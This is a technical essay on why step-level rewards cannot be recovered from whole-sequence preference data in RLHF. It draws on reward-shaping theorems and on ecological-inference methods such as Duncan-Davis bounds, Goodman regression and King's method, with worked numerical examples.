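Some methods use a reward model to steer a language model as it generates text, which requires scores for partial answers. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) observes that a Bradley-Terry model of whole sequences contains no preferences over partial ones. Consequently, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full sequences may assign any real number to a partial sequence, which Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) state as a theorem in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*.

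Their proof defines the score of a partial answer as the sum of its token rewards so far. Training on full sequences determines the scores of complete answers but does not directly constrain the scores of partial ones. The system of equations connecting the two has more unknowns than equations, so many sets of partial scores satisfy it. Rashid and colleagues give the extreme case in which every token earns 0 except the last, which earns the whole score.

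A system with too few equations can still fix some of its unknowns or their differences, such as $r_{aa}-r_{ab}$, so counting equations does not quite finish the argument. Potential shaping completes the argument. It changes the score of a partial answer by $\Phi(s)-\Phi(s_0)$, where $\Phi(s)$ is free for every unfinished prefix. These arbitrary values in the theorem are the free numbers in the count. An analyst can therefore set all the partial scores independently of one another and still reproduce every comparison of complete answers.

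The theorem concerns what the training data permit, and a particular trained network could still produce sensible partial scores. Rashid and colleagues ran a small check on 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They cut the summaries in ten pairs to 25% of their length, ten to 50% and ten to 75%, and left the other ten pairs whole. Two people then picked the more promising summary in each pair. With ties excluded, an ordinary reward model agreed with them on 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened pairs, respectively, and on 80% of the whole ones. With at most ten pairs at each length, chance could account for much of the difference. But the pattern resembles Nikulkov's result on a far larger test set, where an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance when it saw only half of each response.

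### Skalse and colleagues' theorems

Skalse and colleagues work out what six kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, assuming an unlimited supply of each. They call a complete sequence a trajectory, and any finite stretch of behaviour, starting anywhere, a fragment. A lottery yields one of several trajectories with stated probabilities.

| Data | Theorem | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
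| Exact totals of trajectories | 3.7 | Shaping with potential 0 at every starting state; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectories | 3.9 | Shaping with the same potential $k$ at every starting state; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectories | 3.11 | At least the freedom in 3.9, plus multiplication of all rewards by a positive number |
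| Error-free comparisons of lotteries | 3.12 | Exactly the freedom in 3.9, plus multiplication by a positive number |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of fragments | 3.8 | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | 3.10 | Multiplication by a positive number and the rewards of impossible steps; in some tasks, also changes that preserve the order of the rewards and keep zero at zero |

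An impossible step is one the environment never produces, and an unreachable step is one that no trajectory from a starting state contains. Neither kind appears in the data, so the comparisons leave their rewards undetermined.

Theorem 3.9 describes the ordinary case in RLHF, except that in RLHF $k$ can differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) accordingly treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The proof of Theorem 3.9 first recovers every total relative to that of a reference trajectory, whose own total stays unknown, and then applies the earlier argument about finishes.

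Theorem 3.8 seems to remove the ambiguity completely, because comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible step. Its proof compares a single-step fragment with an empty fragment, which earns 0 by definition. If raters prefer the step with probability $P$, then under the Bradley-Terry model its reward is $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. In the small tree, raters could compare the first token a with the first token b directly. They would split evenly if all the reward is on the last token, choose a 73% of the time if first tokens earn the best total still possible, and choose a 27% of the time if first tokens earn the worst.

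The rewards can also be identified without the empty fragment. Comparing single steps gives all rewards up to one common constant, and comparing one step with two steps then fixes that constant. This derivation is also original. Comparisons between fragments of equal length leave the constant undetermined, which is the failure that Knox and colleagues point out for the partial-return model. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of restricting fragment lengths to future work. Their theorem also assumes that raters judge a fragment only by the rewards inside it. If raters judge by regret, comparing the two first tokens yields the optimal advantages, 0 for a and −1 for b, whatever the local rewards are.

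All six theorems assume that raters compare everything the data type allows. In text, any token can follow any prefix, so no step is unreachable in principle, but nobody can collect comparisons of all possible answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition that, for a fixed set of items, Bradley-Terry scores are determined up to one constant if the comparisons form a strongly connected graph, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. With unlimited data, both items in any compared pair win sometimes, so it is enough for a chain of comparisons to link every item to every other.

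If raters in the small tree compared only aa with ab and ba with bb, no such chain would connect the two pairs. The gap between aa and ba would be unknown, and four of the six dimensions would be free instead of three. Many datasets are sparser still. In the Anthropic dialogue data that Rashid and colleagues use, each sample has a prompt and two responses. One such pair would leave five dimensions free in the small tree. A trained reward model still gives a score to every answer nobody compared, but that score comes from how the network generalizes from other examples.

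### How much rests on the noise model

The theorems let us infer more from the choices of fallible raters than from those of perfect ones. Perfect raters in the small tree would always choose aa over ba and ba over ab, and would call ba and bb equal. They would make the same choices whether the totals for aa, ab, ba and bb were 10, 0, 1 and 1 or 2, 0, 1 and 1. Each answer has its own last step, so step rewards can be chosen to produce any totals in that order. Error-free comparisons of complete answers therefore determine only their ranking.

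Bradley-Terry raters choose aa over ba 73% of the time if the reward gap is 1 and 99.99% of the time if it is 9, so we can calculate the gap from the percentage. The noise in their choices therefore carries cardinal information (how much better one answer is) as well as ordinal information (which one is better). Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise lack this property.

The structure of a task can sometimes provide the information that noise would otherwise supply. Skalse and colleagues describe a process with one state and two actions, worth 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the better action once is worth as much as taking the other twice, so perfect raters of fragments report a tie, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In another process, where the first step has a positive reward and every later step earns 0, perfect raters reveal only that the first reward is positive.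 Comparisons between lotteries work in any task. Perfect raters in the small tree would be indifferent between ba for certain and an even chance of aa or ab, which places the value of ba exactly halfway between the other two.

The Bradley-Terry reading also sets the scale of the rewards by convention. Skalse and colleagues multiply each sequence's total reward by a number $\beta$ that describes how precise the raters are. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward changes no percentage, so the data determine the size of the rewards only if someone chooses $\beta$, which is usually set to 1.

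If the assumed curve is wrong, the inferred distances are wrong too. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model 90% of the time and pick at random otherwise. (The calculation is original.) They then choose the better answer at most 95% of the time, however large the gap, so an analyst who overlooks the random choices will never infer a gap above $\ln 19$, or about 2.9, even where the true gap is 10. Smaller gaps shrink less, with 1 becoming 0.89 and 2 becoming 1.68. Two gaps of 1 should add up to a gap of 2, but 0.89 and 0.89 do not add up to 1.68. No set of totals therefore fits all the percentages exactly, and enough data would reveal the mistake. Training a reward model on these choices would still produce totals that fit them approximately.

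Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that the probability of preferring one response to another is an unknown but fixed, never-decreasing function of the gap in their rewards. If the comparisons are rich enough, any two sets of total rewards that fit them equally well agree up to one overall scale and a shift for each prompt. This is because the gap between responses 1 and 3 is the sum of the gaps between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. Any transformation of the gaps must preserve these sums, and with enough triples of responses, only multiplication by a constant does.

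In the small tree, raters choose aa over ba exactly as often as they choose ba over ab. If the unknown curve rises strictly, the two gaps must therefore be equal, whatever the curve's shape. If the gaps had been 2 and 1, four answers would have shown which gap was larger but not the ratio between them.

Kallus still assumes that one curve fits all comparisons. Raters may find some answers harder to judge than others, so a 73% preference could come from a reward gap of 1 with ordinary noise or a gap of 2 with twice as much noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own average reward and its own noise level. Its first proposition is that multiplying all the averages and noise levels by the same number, or adding a constant to the averages, leaves every preference probability unchanged. The paper's remedy is extra information about individual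 responses, which it calls anchors.

Even the ranking cannot be inferred from noisy choices without assumptions about the distribution of the noise, as *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) states. Suppose a rater's impression of how much better one answer is than another is +1 in 73% of cases and −5 in the other 27%. The rater usually chooses the first answer, but on average rates it 0.62 lower than the second. *Time will tell* shows that response times that meet a certain condition can replace such assumptions.

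All of this affects the totals and what the comparisons determine from them, such as the contrast between two last steps, but not how a total divides among its steps. By Theorem 3.7, even exact totals, obtained without raters or noise, would fix only $k$ in the small tree and leave $p$ and $q$ free.

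## Bound the step rewards without further assumptions

Even exact totals don't determine how reward is divided among steps, partly because the Bradley-Terry model allows one step to have a reward of 1,000 and the next a reward of −1,000. If every step reward must lie between 0 and 1, many divisions become impossible, and simple arithmetic shows which ones. Election researchers have used this arithmetic since 1953. They don't have to assume the bounds, because a vote for a candidate counts as either 0 or 1.

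### Duncan and Davis's method of bounds

The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis introduced the method of bounds using data on employed women in Chicago in 1940, and Cho and Manski reproduce those data. Of the 409,853 women, 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. From these totals alone, the share of nonwhite women in domestic service could be anything from 0 to 100%. But at least 6,073 domestic workers must have been white, because there were only 27,601 nonwhite women. Between 1.6% and 8.8% of white women, the much larger group, therefore worked in domestic service.

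The same reasoning applies to steps, although the versions for step rewards in this section are original. Let a sequence have $n_A$ steps of type A with mean reward $m_A$, and $n_B$ steps of type B with mean reward $m_B$. Its total is $G = n_A m_A + n_B m_B$, so

$$m_A = \frac{G - n_B m_B}{n_A}.$$

The A steps earn least when the B steps earn as much as they can, which is 1 each, and most when the B steps earn 0. Since $m_A$ must itself stay between 0 and 1,

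$$\max\!\left(0,\frac{G-n_B}{n_A}\right) \;\le\; m_A \;\le\; \min\!\left(1,\frac{G}{n_A}\right).$$

Take a ten-step solution to a mathematics problem, with four steps of algebra and six of explanation.

| Total | Mean of the algebra steps | Mean of the explanation steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.33 |
| 6 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 to 1 |
| 9 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.83 to 1 |

If the total is 9, the explanation steps can contribute at most 6, so the algebra steps must contribute at least 3. If the total is 6, the explanation steps could contribute anywhere from 2 to all 6, so the algebra mean could be anything from 0 to 1. The lower bound on the algebra mean is above 0 only if the total exceeds the number of explanation steps, and the upper bound is below 1 only if the total is less than the number of algebra steps.

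These bounds are sharp. Every value inside them fits the total, so narrowing them requires more information. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding result for any known range of outcomes. The bounds can also be used to check a point estimate, as Kuriwaki and McCartan suggest for elections. An estimate outside the bounds is a sign that the assumptions behind it are wrong. For example, an algebra mean of 0.5 for the solution with a total of 9 would fail this check.

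The bounds from one total never show which type of step is worth more, because every step could earn exactly a tenth of the total, making the two means equal. For a total of 6, the algebra mean minus the explanation mean can be anywhere from −1 to 0.67.

Several solutions with different mixes of steps can give narrower bounds than a single solution. If one solution contains only algebra, its mean algebra reward is its total divided by its length. A second solution containing only explanation would give a mean explanation reward to compare with it. Mixed solutions help less. Suppose three solutions each have four algebra steps and six explanation steps, with no steps in common, and their totals are 2, 6 and 9. Their algebra rewards sum to at least 0, 0 and 3, and at most 2, 4 and 4, respectively. The mean over all twelve algebra steps is therefore between 0.25 and 0.83. But the interval for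 each solution is the same as before, because one solution's total doesn't limit the rewards in another.

### Bounds for a single step

To bound one step in a sequence of $n$ steps, treat it as a type of its own, with $n_A = 1$ and $n_B = n - 1$:

$$\max\big(0,\,G-(n-1)\big)\;\le\; r_t \;\le\; \min(1,\,G).$$

In a ten-step solution with a total of 9.5, every step must earn at least 0.5. With a total between 1 and 9, any one step could earn anything from 0 to 1. So the bound is informative only if the average reward per step is above $1-1/n$ or below $1/n$. That means above 0.9 or below 0.1 for ten steps, and above 0.9967 or below 0.0033 for a response of 300 tokens. For any fixed average strictly between 0 and 1, the bound stops being informative once the response is long enough.

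Bounds for types of step don't weaken in this way, because they depend on the proportions of the types and the average reward, not on length. With 40 algebra steps, 60 explanation steps and a total reward of 90, the mean reward for an algebra step is still between 0.75 and 1.

The total also restricts the step rewards jointly. If ten steps have a total reward of 6, at least three must have rewards of 0.5 or more, because two steps at the maximum of 1 and eight below 0.5 would add up to less than 6. The total does not show which steps these are, which is the information a coloured picture of token rewards is meant to give.

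### Bounds from comparisons

Raters who compare two answers reveal at most the gap $D = G_1 - G_2$. Let the second answer have $n_2$ steps. Its total lies between 0 and $n_2$, so the first answer's total is at least $D$ and at most $n_2 + D$. Putting these extremes into the earlier formula gives

$$\max\!\left(0,\frac{D-n_B}{n_A}\right)\;\le\; m_A \;\le\; \min\!\left(1,\frac{n_2+D}{n_A}\right),$$

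where $n_A$, $n_B$ and $m_A$ refer to the first answer.

Suppose both solutions have ten steps, and the first has the usual four algebra steps and six explanation steps. If $D=3$, the first total could be anywhere from 3 to 10, and the algebra mean could be anything from 0 to 1. If $D=9$, the first total is at least 9, so the algebra mean is between 0.75 and 1. The second solution's total is then at most 1, so if it also has four algebra steps, their mean is at most 0.25.

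A gap of 9 is enormous under the Bradley-Terry model. Raters would prefer the first solution about 99.99% of the time, with one dissent in roughly 8,100 comparisons. The lower bound for algebra is informative only when the gap exceeds 6, where the preference is 99.75%. It is uninformative at a gap of 3, even though the preference there is already 95%. With 40 algebra steps and 60 explanation steps, the gap would have to exceed 60, which implies fewer than one dissent in $10^{26}$ comparisons.

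Careless raters make such gaps impossible to measure directly. Even if only one choice in a hundred is random, an analyst who doesn't account for this will never infer a gap above $\ln 199$, about 5.3. The gap needed is 6.

Comparisons with intermediate answers can get around this problem. If answer 1 beats answer 2 by 3, answer 2 beats answer 3 by 3, and answer 3 beats answer 4 by 3, then the model puts answers 1 and 4 9 points apart, although raters preferred the better answer in each compared pair only about 95% of the time. If one choice in a hundred were random, each gap of 3 would look like 2.9, and the total gap would be 8.7. The method works only if the set includes both a nearly perfect answer and a nearly worthless one, and it recovers only the totals. For ten-step answers, whose totals range from 0 to 10, the total of answer 2 must be between 6 and 7, but its algebra mean can still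 be anything from 0 to 1.

The bounds also depend on the raters' precision $\beta$, because the percentages determine only the product $\beta D$. Setting $\beta$ to 1 is a harmless convention when rewards have no limits, but it becomes an assumption about the raters once every reward must lie between 0 and 1. If $\beta = 1$, a 95% preference implies a gap of 3, which leaves the algebra mean unrestricted. If $\beta = 1/3$, the same preference implies a gap of 9 and an algebra mean of at least 0.75. The data rule out only values of $\beta$ that are too small. For example, $\beta = 1/4$ would imply a gap of 12, but two ten-step solutions can differ by at most 10.

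### Why the range limit matters

If each step reward may be anything from $\ell$ to $u$, the bounds for a known total become

$$\max\!\left(\ell,\frac{G-u\,n_B}{n_A}\right)\;\le\; m_A\;\le\;\min\!\left(u,\frac{G-\ell\, n_B}{n_A}\right).$$

For the solution with a total of 6, limiting each step reward to between −2 and 2 puts the algebra mean between −1.5 and 2, and limiting it to between −10 and 10 puts the mean between −10 and 10. As the allowed range widens without limit, so do the bounds on the mean. Without a limit on the step rewards, an analyst can choose any algebra mean $m$ and still match the total by giving each explanation step $(6-4m)/6$. Potential shaping can likewise move any amount of reward from one step to another.

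A minimum reward without a maximum can still sometimes help. For example, if rewards can't be negative, a known total of 6 keeps the algebra mean at or below 1.5. Knowing only the gap between two totals no longer helps, because both totals could be arbitrarily large.

Comparisons can rule out a proposed range for the step rewards. In the tree with four answers, aa and ab differ only in their last token, and their totals differ by 2. No two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 2, so at $\beta=1$ the comparisons rule out that range. A range from −1 to 1 does fit, and it forces the last token of aa to earn exactly 1 and that of ab exactly −1. But the reward of first token a minus that of first token b can be anything from −1 to 1, so we still can't tell which first token is better.

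A successful fit doesn't establish the range, either. Developers can build a reward model whose step scores always lie between 0 and 1, but the raters' own step rewards may still fall outside that range. A rater might think one dangerous sentence outweighs ten helpful ones. The range must come from knowledge of how the raters judge, or from instructions they demonstrably follow.

### Cross and Manski's bounds for combined data

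Duncan and Davis considered two groups and two outcomes. Cross and Manski generalized the problem to any number of groups and to outcomes with many values. The analyst has one data source that links outcomes to districts and another that links group membership to districts, but none that links all three. A "short" regression gives the average outcome in each district. The analyst wants the "long" regression, which gives the average outcome for each group in each district. Cross and Manski describe every long regression that agrees with both sources.

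If a single group makes up 40% of the district, its mean outcome is lowest when its members have the lowest 40% of the district's outcomes and highest when they have the highest 40%. When outcomes can only be 0 or 1, these limits are the same as Duncan and Davis's bounds. For several groups at once, the feasible combinations of means form a convex region that can be computed because it has finitely many corners. Cross and Manski could calculate this region exactly only for outcomes with finitely many values, and Molinari and Peski (2006) removed that restriction in *Generalization of a Result on "Regressions, Short and Long"*.

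Knowing the whole distribution of step rewards can narrow the bounds considerably. Suppose an analyst somehow knew that four steps of the ten-step solution earned 0.3 and six earned 0.8, for a total of 6, but not which steps were which. The algebra mean could then range from 0.3, if the algebra steps were the four low ones, to 0.8, if they were all high ones. This interval is half as wide as the one from 0 to 1 that the total alone allows.

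Preferences between whole answers don't provide such a list. *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (Moon, 2025) covers the case where an analyst knows only a group's average and the range of possible outcomes. It shows that this case is equivalent to one in which every outcome is at either the top or the bottom of the range, in proportions that give the known average. For step rewards, Cross and Manski's bounds therefore reduce to Duncan and Davis's.

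Cross and Manski used their method to ask how the 1996 US presidential election would have turned out with the mix of ages and ethnicities forecast for later years. They assumed that each group in each state would still have voted as it did in 1996, although how each group voted is unknown. The Democrats won 379 electoral votes that year and needed 270. According to Cho and Manski's figures, the Democrats would have received between 302 and 477 with the population forecast for 2004, so they would still have won. With the population forecast for 2020, the bounds were 51 and 538. The bounds were wider because the 2020 population differed more from that of 1996, so the result depended more on how each group voted.

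Predictions about rewritten answers follow the same pattern. If one explanation step in the solution with a total of 6 became an algebra step, and the two means stayed the same, the new total would be $6 + m_A - m_B$, which is between 5 and 6.67. If all six explanation steps became algebra, the total could be anything from 0 to 10. An analyst can therefore usefully bound the effect of a small change in the mix of steps without knowing the mean reward of either type. But the means may change, since the remaining explanation steps may matter more in a solution with more algebra.

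### How wide the bounds are in practice

*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) extends Duncan and Davis's bounds to variables that can take any value from 0 to 1, and uses the width of the bounds as an index of how misleading group data could be.

By that measure, Moon's data on school examinations in Rhode Island could be almost completely misleading. She wanted to estimate the gap in spring 2019 pass rates, in grades 3 to 8, between white and non-white students with the same economic and English-learner status. The state publishes the share of students with each characteristic, but not with each combination. For mathematics, among students who were neither economically disadvantaged nor learning English, the white pass rate minus the non-white pass rate could be between −0.974 and 0.897. For the other three combinations of economic and English-learner status, the bounds were −1 and 1, the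 widest possible.

Moon then assumed that disadvantaged students in each county pass no more often than other students of the same race and language status. This narrowed the first interval only to between −0.909 and 0.897. A much stronger assumption, that students with the same characteristics pass at the same rate in every county, left no possible values, so the data refuted it. The totals were therefore enough to reject an assumption, though on their own they barely narrowed the answer.

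These intervals are probably wider than necessary. Moon combined school districts into four counties to keep the computation manageable, which hid the variation between districts. Analysts of text also have an advantage, because they can read every step and count every combination of characteristics. Moon also argues that a gap of zero can never be ruled out, since all students in a county could have the same pass rate. That is true of a single county, as it is of a single solution, but not always of several together. If one county were entirely white and another entirely non-white, the difference between their pass rates would be exactly the gap.

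Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, obtained much narrower bounds by adding an assumption about how behaviour varies with a precinct's make-up. Let $x$ be the black share of a precinct's voters. They assume that average support for a candidate among the other voters follows a straight line, $w_0 + w_1x$, and that support among black voters follows another. This is weaker than the constancy assumption behind Goodman's regression, which makes both lines flat. The precinct results determine $w_0$ but leave $w_1$ free. Knowing $w_1$ would also determine the intercept and slope of the line for black voters.

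The method of bounds limits $w_1$ because the line must stay between the average lower and upper bounds at every value of $x$. Suppose a candidate wins 10% in every precinct, and the black share is spread evenly from 0 to 1. In a precinct with almost no black voters, the other voters' support must be close to 10%, so $w_0=0.1$. The slope $w_1$ must then lie between −0.1 and 0.1. If the precincts are equal in size, overall black support must be between 6.7% and 13.3%, whereas Duncan and Davis's bounds alone would put it between 1% and 19%. Jiang and colleagues widen the regression interval to allow for sampling error, then report its overlap with the Duncan–Davis interval.

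They tested the method on 459 datasets with known true answers, including literacy by race in 1910 and mortality by gender. They kept a dataset only if the two intervals overlapped and Duncan and Davis's interval was narrower than 0.7, which left 181. With a moderate allowance for sampling error, the new intervals averaged 55% of the width of the old ones and contained the true answer in 177 cases. The later version of the study, *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, covers 8,430 datasets. For the 88% that fit its selection rule, the method cuts the width by about 44% on average, and the new interval contains the true answer about 99% of the time. The other 12% keep Duncan and Davis's bounds.

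The straight-line assumption can fail in ways that are undetectable from the precinct totals. Jiang and colleagues construct an example in which a candidate wins exactly a third of the vote in every precinct. In a precinct where a share $x$ of voters is black, black support is $x^2/3$ and support among other voters is $(1+x+x^2)/3$, so the variation cancels in the total. True black support across the district is 16.7%, but the method gives an interval from 22.2% to 44.4%, however many precincts there are. Duncan and Davis's bounds, from 11.1% to 55.6%, contain the true value.

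Jiang and colleagues consider such exact cancellation rare, and their tests on real data support them for social statistics. Nobody has a comparable collection of responses with known step rewards on which to run such tests. Applying the method to step rewards would require assuming that the average reward of an algebra step changes linearly with the share of algebra in the solution. The solutions would also need to vary widely in that share. Most of the method's failures came from data on gender, where nearly every area is close to half male and half female. Answers to the same prompt may vary just as little in their mix of steps. Elzayn and colleagues assume less, specifying only the signs of certain associations.

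## Check averages by type of step for aggregation bias

Bounds on the average reward for a type of step are often too wide to use. An analyst can instead get a single estimate by regressing each solution's total reward on the number of steps of each type. But if, for example, checking steps have higher rewards in solutions that contain many of them, the estimate suffers from aggregation bias, which more data won't remove.

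### Robinson's correlations

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950), the classic warning about aggregation bias, compared correlations across areas with correlations across people in the 1930 US census. Across the Census Bureau's nine divisions, the Black share of the population and the illiteracy rate had a correlation of 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. The correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was positive across individuals (0.118), since about 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3% of the native-born. Across divisions it was negative (−0.619), because immigrants tended to live where illiteracy was low.

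Like precinct results, the division totals fit many patterns of individual behaviour. Robinson's two area correlations also depend on the choice of areas. They were 0.773 and −0.526 when calculated across 48 states instead of nine divisions.

Reward scores can mislead in the same way. Suppose language models that check their work more often have higher average scores. Each model then corresponds to a census division. Within a single response, a checking step might still score higher than the steps around it, the same, or lower.

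### Goodman's regression

Leo Goodman described in 1953 how a regression can recover group averages from area totals. The analyst regresses each area's result on the shares of the groups living there, with no intercept, and takes each coefficient as that group's average. This works under the weaker form of the constancy assumption, which lets a group's behaviour vary between areas, but only in ways unrelated to the areas' make-up and size. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that Goodman warned against relying on this assumption.

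The following version for steps is original. Let $n_{ik}$ be the number of steps of type $k$ in sequence $i$, and let $m_k$ be the average reward of that type. If the averages are the same in every sequence, then for two answers to one prompt

$$G_i - G_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(n_{ik}-n_{jk})\,m_k .$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the left side equals the log-odds of the preference, so a logistic regression of raters' choices on the differences in counts estimates the averages directly.

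The differences in counts form a table with one row per comparison and one column per type of step. The regression determines all $K$ averages if and only if this table has rank $K$, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least $K$ comparisons.

If both answers in every comparison have the same length, each row sums to zero and the condition fails, because adding a constant to every $m_k$ changes no gap. Suppose a solution with four algebra steps and six explanation steps has a total 0.4 higher than one with six algebra steps and four explanation steps. Explanation steps then average 0.2 more than algebra steps, but the averages could be 0.4 for explanation and 0.2 for algebra, or −0.6 and −0.8. A comparison between answers of different lengths determines the constant. If the first solution's total is also 1.2 higher than that of a solution with four algebra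 steps and three explanation steps, the three extra explanation steps add 1.2, so the averages are 0.4 for explanation and 0.2 for algebra.

Comparing responses of different lengths is not always enough to identify the average for every type of step. If every response contains exactly one step that states the final answer, that step's column is all zeros and its average stays unknown. If a model always follows an algebra step with an explanation step, the comparisons determine only the sum of their averages.

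An analyst who doubts constancy can split the types more finely, for instance by separating checks that redo a calculation from checks that consist only of a remark like "this looks right". This makes constancy more believable, but it adds columns to the table and requires more independent variation. If every token in every context is its own type, constancy holds trivially but the rank condition fails, which brings back the ambiguity of potential shaping.

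### Two worlds with the same totals

Suppose an analyst knows the exact total reward of each mathematics solution and divides the steps into checks and other steps. Let $x$ be the share of checks in a solution. In world 1, every check earns 0.8 and every other step earns 0.2. In world 2, every step in a solution earns $0.2+0.6x$, whether or not it is a check. A solution's average reward per step is the same in both worlds, since $0.8x + 0.2(1-x) = 0.2+0.6x$. The table shows four solutions of ten steps each.

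| Share of checks | Total | World 1: each check | World 1: each other step | World 2: every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | none | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.8 | none | 0.8 |

Goodman's regression fits the line $0.2+0.6x$ in both worlds and gives checks an advantage of 0.6. That is correct in world 1, but in world 2 the true advantage inside every solution is 0. The data are exact and the line fits them perfectly in both worlds, so the constancy assumption is the only reason to prefer world 1.

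The worlds differ by potential shaping. A per-step reward can depend only on the step and its prefix, so suppose that each solution's opening step states a plan that fixes $x$. After $t$ steps, of which $c$ were checks, let the potential be $0.6(xt-c)$. It is zero at the start and at the end, when the solution has made all its planned checks. Each check changes the potential by $0.6x-0.6$, and every other step changes it by $0.6x$. Adding these changes to the rewards of 0.8 for a check and 0.2 for any other step gives $0.2+0.6x$ in both cases. Every complete solution therefore has the same total in both worlds, so comparing complete solutions can't tell them apart. Replacing an ordinary step with a check in a ten-step solution raises the total by 0.6 in either world, and the worlds differ only in which steps receive the increase.

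The straight-line model of Jiang and colleagues contains both worlds as special cases. If other steps average $w_0+w_1x$ and checks average $b_0+b_1x$, the mean reward per step is

$$w_0+(b_0-w_0+w_1)\,x+(b_1-w_1)\,x^2 .$$

The totals again do not determine $w_1$. In the example the coefficients are 0.2, 0.6 and 0, and the advantage of a check inside a solution is $0.6-w_1$. World 1 has $w_1=0$ and world 2 has $w_1=0.6$. Even if every step reward must lie between 0 and 1 and $x$ covers the whole range, $w_1$ can range from −0.2 to 0.8, so a check's reward could be up to 0.2 lower than its neighbours'. Jiang and colleagues list earlier proposals for choosing $w_1$: zero, minus half the coefficient of $x^2$, or minus that coefficient when it is negative and zero otherwise. All three give zero here, which selects world 1 without evidence.

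A curved relationship between $x$ and the mean reward would refute constancy, because the $x^2$ term appears only if at least one type's average changes with the mix. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) argues that regressions can test for aggregation bias in this way when group behaviour varies at random between areas. But when both types' averages change at the same rate, as in world 2, the $x^2$ terms cancel and the test misses the bias. The estimated gap can also be right despite a curve, if the changes in the two groups offset each other, as Elzayn and colleagues show.

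### The neighbourhood model

World 2 resembles an argument from a voting-rights trial. In 1989 plaintiffs suing Los Angeles County used Goodman's regression to show that Hispanic residents voted differently from others. In *Ecological regression and voting rights* (1990), Freedman, Klein and colleagues replied with a neighbourhood model, which assumes that Hispanic and non-Hispanic voters in the same precinct vote alike. They consulted for the county's lawyers, and three of them testified at the trial.

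In one precinct with 50 Hispanic and 450 non-Hispanic registrants, the Hispanic candidate for sheriff, Feliciano, received 40 votes. The neighbourhood model divides these votes in proportion to each group's share of registrants, giving 4 Hispanic votes and 36 others. The regression estimates 9.2 and 33.3, a total of 42.5. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a linear version of the neighbourhood model, which uses the same regression line and so predicts the same total, but divides it into 4.25 and 38.25. The regression and the linear neighbourhood model interpret the slope of that line differently.

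In a State Assembly race, the regression estimated support for a candidate named Reza at 231% among Hispanic voters and 19% among other voters. The neighbourhood model estimated 39% and 34%. The neighbourhood model can't produce impossible estimates, so the plausibility of these numbers isn't evidence that it is right.

Freedman and colleagues could compare the models with the truth for party registration, because the records showed both party and surname.

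| Share registered as Democrats | Hispanic | Non-Hispanic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 66.8% | 53.5% | 13.3 |
| Regression | 80.5% | 50.1% | 30.4 |
| Neighbourhood model | 61.0% | 54.5% | 6.5 |

The neighbourhood model came closer but missed half the gap. The regression exaggerated the gap because its constancy assumption failed. The Democratic share of Hispanic registrants rose from about 54% in precincts with few Hispanic residents to 90% in those where nearly everyone was Hispanic. In elections with exit polls, each model was right in some cases and wrong in others. Freedman and colleagues concluded that precinct totals alone cannot seriously test either model, and recommended surveys.

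A neighbourhood model of a response would give every step an equal share of the total. Applied to the four solutions in the earlier table, it gives checks an average reward of 0.66 and other steps 0.31, because most of the checks are in the solutions with high totals. In world 2 this overall gap of 0.35 between checks and other steps is correct, even though checks have no advantage inside any solution. In world 1 the correct gap is 0.6. Equal shares fit any set of totals, so no totals could refute the model. Whether its assumption holds also depends on the choice of unit. Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that if the assumption holds for precincts, it generally fails for counties. Likewise, if all the steps in a paragraph earn the same reward but paragraphs differ, the types of step will usually have unequal averages over the whole response.

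### King's method and its critics

Gary King offered a more elaborate method in his 1997 book, *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*. A precinct's result and make-up restrict the two groups' support rates to a line segment, whose ends give the Duncan–Davis bounds. King assumes that the pairs of rates in all precincts come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate falls below 0 or above 1. His method estimates this distribution from all the precincts, then uses it to estimate where each precinct's pair lies on its segment. Unlike Goodman's regression, it gives every precinct an estimate that is within the possible range.

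King tested the method on data where individual behaviour was known, and claimed that it gave realistic margins of error and could work even when its assumptions failed. Freedman and three co-authors disagreed in a 1998 review, later reprinted as *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2012). In their test data, King's estimates were far from the truth and similar to those from ordinary regression, while the neighbourhood model was more accurate. The method's diagnostics also failed to show when it had gone wrong. King replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999) that the critics raised interesting issues but also misrepresented some.

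Kuriwaki and McCartan side with the critics on the central question. In King's basic model, each precinct's pair of rates comes from the same distribution whatever the precinct's make-up, so the expected rates can't depend on the make-up. Goodman's regression needs the same assumption. King's method often reduces error from small samples because it uses the bounds, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when the assumption fails. The dispute is partly about words, since King also calls impossible estimates aggregation bias, and his method does prevent those. His book also discusses covariates (other measured features of an area), though the basic model includes none.

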